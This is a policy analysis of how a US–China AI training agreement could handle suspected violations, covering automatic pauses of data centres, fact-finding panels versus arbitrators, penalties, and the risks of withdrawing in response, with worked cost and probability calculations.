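Stopping a training run halfway prevents less than one might expect, because the developer will have saved copies of the partly trained model. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to finished models that gives a rough estimate of the capability lost. A run stopped at 58 percent falls short of the full run by 0.168 × ln(1/0.58), or about 0.09 on their capability scale. At the average rate of progress they found, better algorithms would make up that difference in less than four months. Stopping it on day 2 would leave a shortfall of about 0.45, or 18 months of progress. The true losses are probably larger, since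 a run cut short usually produces a worse model than one planned to be short. But the comparison suggests that an early pause matters much more than a slightly faster ruling.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence. Monitors could ask for clarification, investigate the site more closely, or use methods that would normally be too intrusive. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the inquiry. The parties could also impose part of a penalty without waiting for proof.

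A pause is expensive if the site turns out to be innocent. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle H100s cost $4.8 million a day. A pause from day 2 to day 17 would cost $72 million. Let *p* be the chance that the site hides a violation, *B* the benefit of stopping a real violation, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. The pause is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

After one flag, *p* is 49 percent, so *B* must exceed about $76 million. After two independent flags, *B* need only exceed about $4 million. A government that feared a rival's secret model would probably set *B* far above either figure, so the calculation favours pausing early. But it leaves out users who depend on the data centre and the possibility that a government will make accusations just to slow its rival.

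Compensation would help with both problems. The accusing government could deposit money before a pause and forfeit it to the operator if the inquiry cleared the site. Much of the cost of a mistake would then be, in Guzman's terms, a transfer from the government to the operator, and governments would be more reluctant to make weak accusations.

Monitors could also use a milder pause by temporarily imposing the slow connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. The site could keep answering text questions while monitors took hashes of the operator's logs and saved models to preserve the evidence.

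None of this works for chips that the monitors don't know about. As Baker and colleagues note, a pause gives assurance only about declared clusters. If a suspicious building is supposedly an aluminium works, inspectors have to get inside before they can pause anything.

If both governments had to approve a pause, the accused government would probably refuse, so the pause would have to start automatically when the evidence met a set standard. It could end after 14 days unless the inquiry found stronger evidence. This would limit the harm from mistakes, although a government could still try to obstruct inspectors until the pause ended.

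Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat such obstruction as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a hidden one. The first option seems safer. Iraq kept inspectors out of palaces that held no banned weapons, so presuming guilt would have been wrong. Refusing access could instead extend the pause automatically, whatever the reason.

Several weak cases can also add up to a strong one. If three sites each have a 49 percent chance of hiding a violation, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is hiding a violation is 87 percent. A government could exploit a system that dismissed each case separately. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this, but these would still punish some innocent operators. More frequent checks at all three sites would be a better response, at least until the evidence improved.

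### Choosing the judge

The example agreement could give the decision to the two governments, a political council, a technical panel or arbitrators.

| Judge | Likely speed | Can the accused block a finding? | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments | Days, if both cooperate | Yes | They can use secret intelligence and compromise quietly | The accused helps judge its own case |
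| Political council | Days to months | Depends on the voting rule | It can weigh the wider consequences | Members may vote with their allies |
| Technical panel | Days to weeks | No, but it can refuse access | It understands the evidence | It has no special competence to choose penalties |
| Arbitrators | Weeks to months | No, once appointed | Other countries may trust their ruling | They are slow, and governments may withhold secret evidence |

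Leaving disputes to the two governments is fastest when the problem is a misunderstanding. But Guzman points out that in a serious dispute, an injured state needs a disinterested judge to show credibly that the other was at fault. A council doesn't solve this problem if the accused can veto its decisions, as it can in MIRI's latest draft. Adding neutral members would help only if they could outvote the accused, and neither great power seems likely to accept that for lasting penalties.

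The strongest candidate for the early decisions is a technical panel that establishes the facts and leaves lasting penalties to someone else. Separating the two jobs makes sense partly because they need different skills. Engineers can determine how many chip-hours an operator has failed to explain, but they have no special authority to judge whether those hours justify a trade dispute.

The false-alarm calculation gives another reason to separate them. The test in that example flags violators 18 times as often as innocent sites (90 percent against 5 percent). After one flag, a government that thought there was a 5 percent chance of cheating should raise its estimate to 49 percent, and a more suspicious government that started at 30 percent should raise its estimate to 89 percent. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they will want different responses. If the panel reported "a 49 percent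 chance of a violation", it would be taking the more trusting government's side. It should report the factor of 18 and let each government combine it with its own view. A second independent flag would raise the two estimates to 94 and 99 percent, so better evidence would also bring the governments' estimates closer.

Separating fact-finding from decisions about penalties does not protect the findings from political attack. Syria and Russia disputed the findings of the chemical weapons investigators even though those investigators could not impose penalties. Separation can also allow governments to do nothing, as the Security Council largely did after the International Atomic Energy Agency first referred North Korea to it. The drafters could attach to each level of evidence a default consequence that would apply unless both governments agreed to lift it. But the more consequences the panel's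 report triggered automatically, the more pressure its members would face.

A reasonable compromise for the example agreement would be to let the panel's report trigger only temporary measures, such as an inspection or a short pause. To avoid delay when a dispute begins, each government could appoint two members in advance and the two governments could agree on a neutral chair. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty, but concedes that this creates no shared assurance if the parties don't trust the panel.

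Arbitrators would be more useful after a run had stopped. They could decide whether several jobs counted as one run, or how much an accuser owed for a needless pause. These questions are fairly precise and have lower stakes, so by Guzman's reasoning governments should be more willing to accept a binding ruling.

### Penalties and who gains from them

Guzman prefers penalties that transfer value from the violator to the injured party over penalties that leave both worse off. When the evidence is uncertain, it also matters whether the governments can undo the penalty.

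| Consequence | What the accused loses | What the accuser gains | Joint loss or transfer | If the finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The payment | The payment | Transfer | Repay it with interest |
| Surrender of chips | The chips and the income from them | The chips, if it receives them | Transfer if handed over, mostly a joint loss if destroyed | Return or replace them, though the accused has lost time |
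| Tighter inspection | Working time and possibly secrets | Assurance and possibly secrets | Some of each | Inspectors can't forget what they saw |
| Loss of market access | Sales | Protection for some companies, at its consumers' expense | Mostly a joint loss | Restore access, though not the lost sales |
| End of the accuser's declarations | Its view of the accuser's training | More secrecy | Depends on whether a race follows | Resume declarations, though a race may have begun |

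Money is the simplest transfer, but Guzman knew of only one non-commercial arrangement between states that used it, within the European Union. He suggests that governments may doubt that payments deter violations, find it politically awkward to pay or accept them, or expect violators not to pay. The United States and China could reduce the risk of nonpayment by depositing money in a third country beforehand.

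The size of the payments would be a greater obstacle. Suppose a secret run is worth $10 billion to a government that would keep the model even if caught, and the chance of an adverse ruling is 50 percent. The fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the run. Payments are therefore a better remedy for late declarations and needless pauses than for deliberate secret runs.

Surrendering chips would at least make a second violation harder. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s are worth $300 million. The United States restricts China's access to such chips, so it is very unlikely to agree to give China any if it commits a violation. A third country could hold the chips instead, but the injured government would gain only the assurance that its rival had less computing power.

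Tighter inspection is a better response to weak evidence because it produces more evidence. Loss of market access produces none and hurts both economies.

### When both sides fear a race

The remaining option is for the injured state to stop complying too. Guzman says this partly transfers value from the violator to the injured state, but he sees no guarantee that the injured state will gain as much as the violator loses.

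Suppose China hides a training run and the United States responds by no longer declaring its own. Let *c* be the burden of declarations on the United States, in lost secrecy and effort, *b* their value to China, and *r* the loss to each country if the new secrecy drives both to train faster and less carefully. The United States gains *c* − *r*, and China loses *b* + *r*. Together they lose *b* + 2*r* − *c*.

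The numbers below are invented, with *b* and *c* both set at 3.

| Cost of a race to each country (*r*) | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −7 | −8 |

If neither country fears a race, Guzman's remark holds exactly in this example, and withdrawal works like a transfer from China to the United States. If they fear one mildly, part of that transfer becomes a joint loss. If a race would hurt the United States more than keeping its training secret would help it, withdrawal hurts the United States as well, so China may not believe a threat to withdraw. This is awkward for the example agreement, because fear of a race is one of the main reasons to sign it.

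The result changes if China's secret run has already started a race, because American withdrawal adds little to *r* and the United States gives up less by carrying out its threat. But the threat has failed by then, and China may not care much about losing the declarations. Russia, for example, didn't return to the New START inspections when the United States began withholding its own data.

False alarms make full withdrawal even more dangerous. If the United States withdrew after every flag raised by a single test, with two flags a year, the chance of at least one needless withdrawal in a year would be 76 percent. Requiring much stronger evidence and withdrawing gradually would be safer. For example, the United States could delay each declaration by 30 days until China admitted inspectors. China would lose timely warning of American runs but would still learn about them a month later, so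 it would have less reason to assume the worst.
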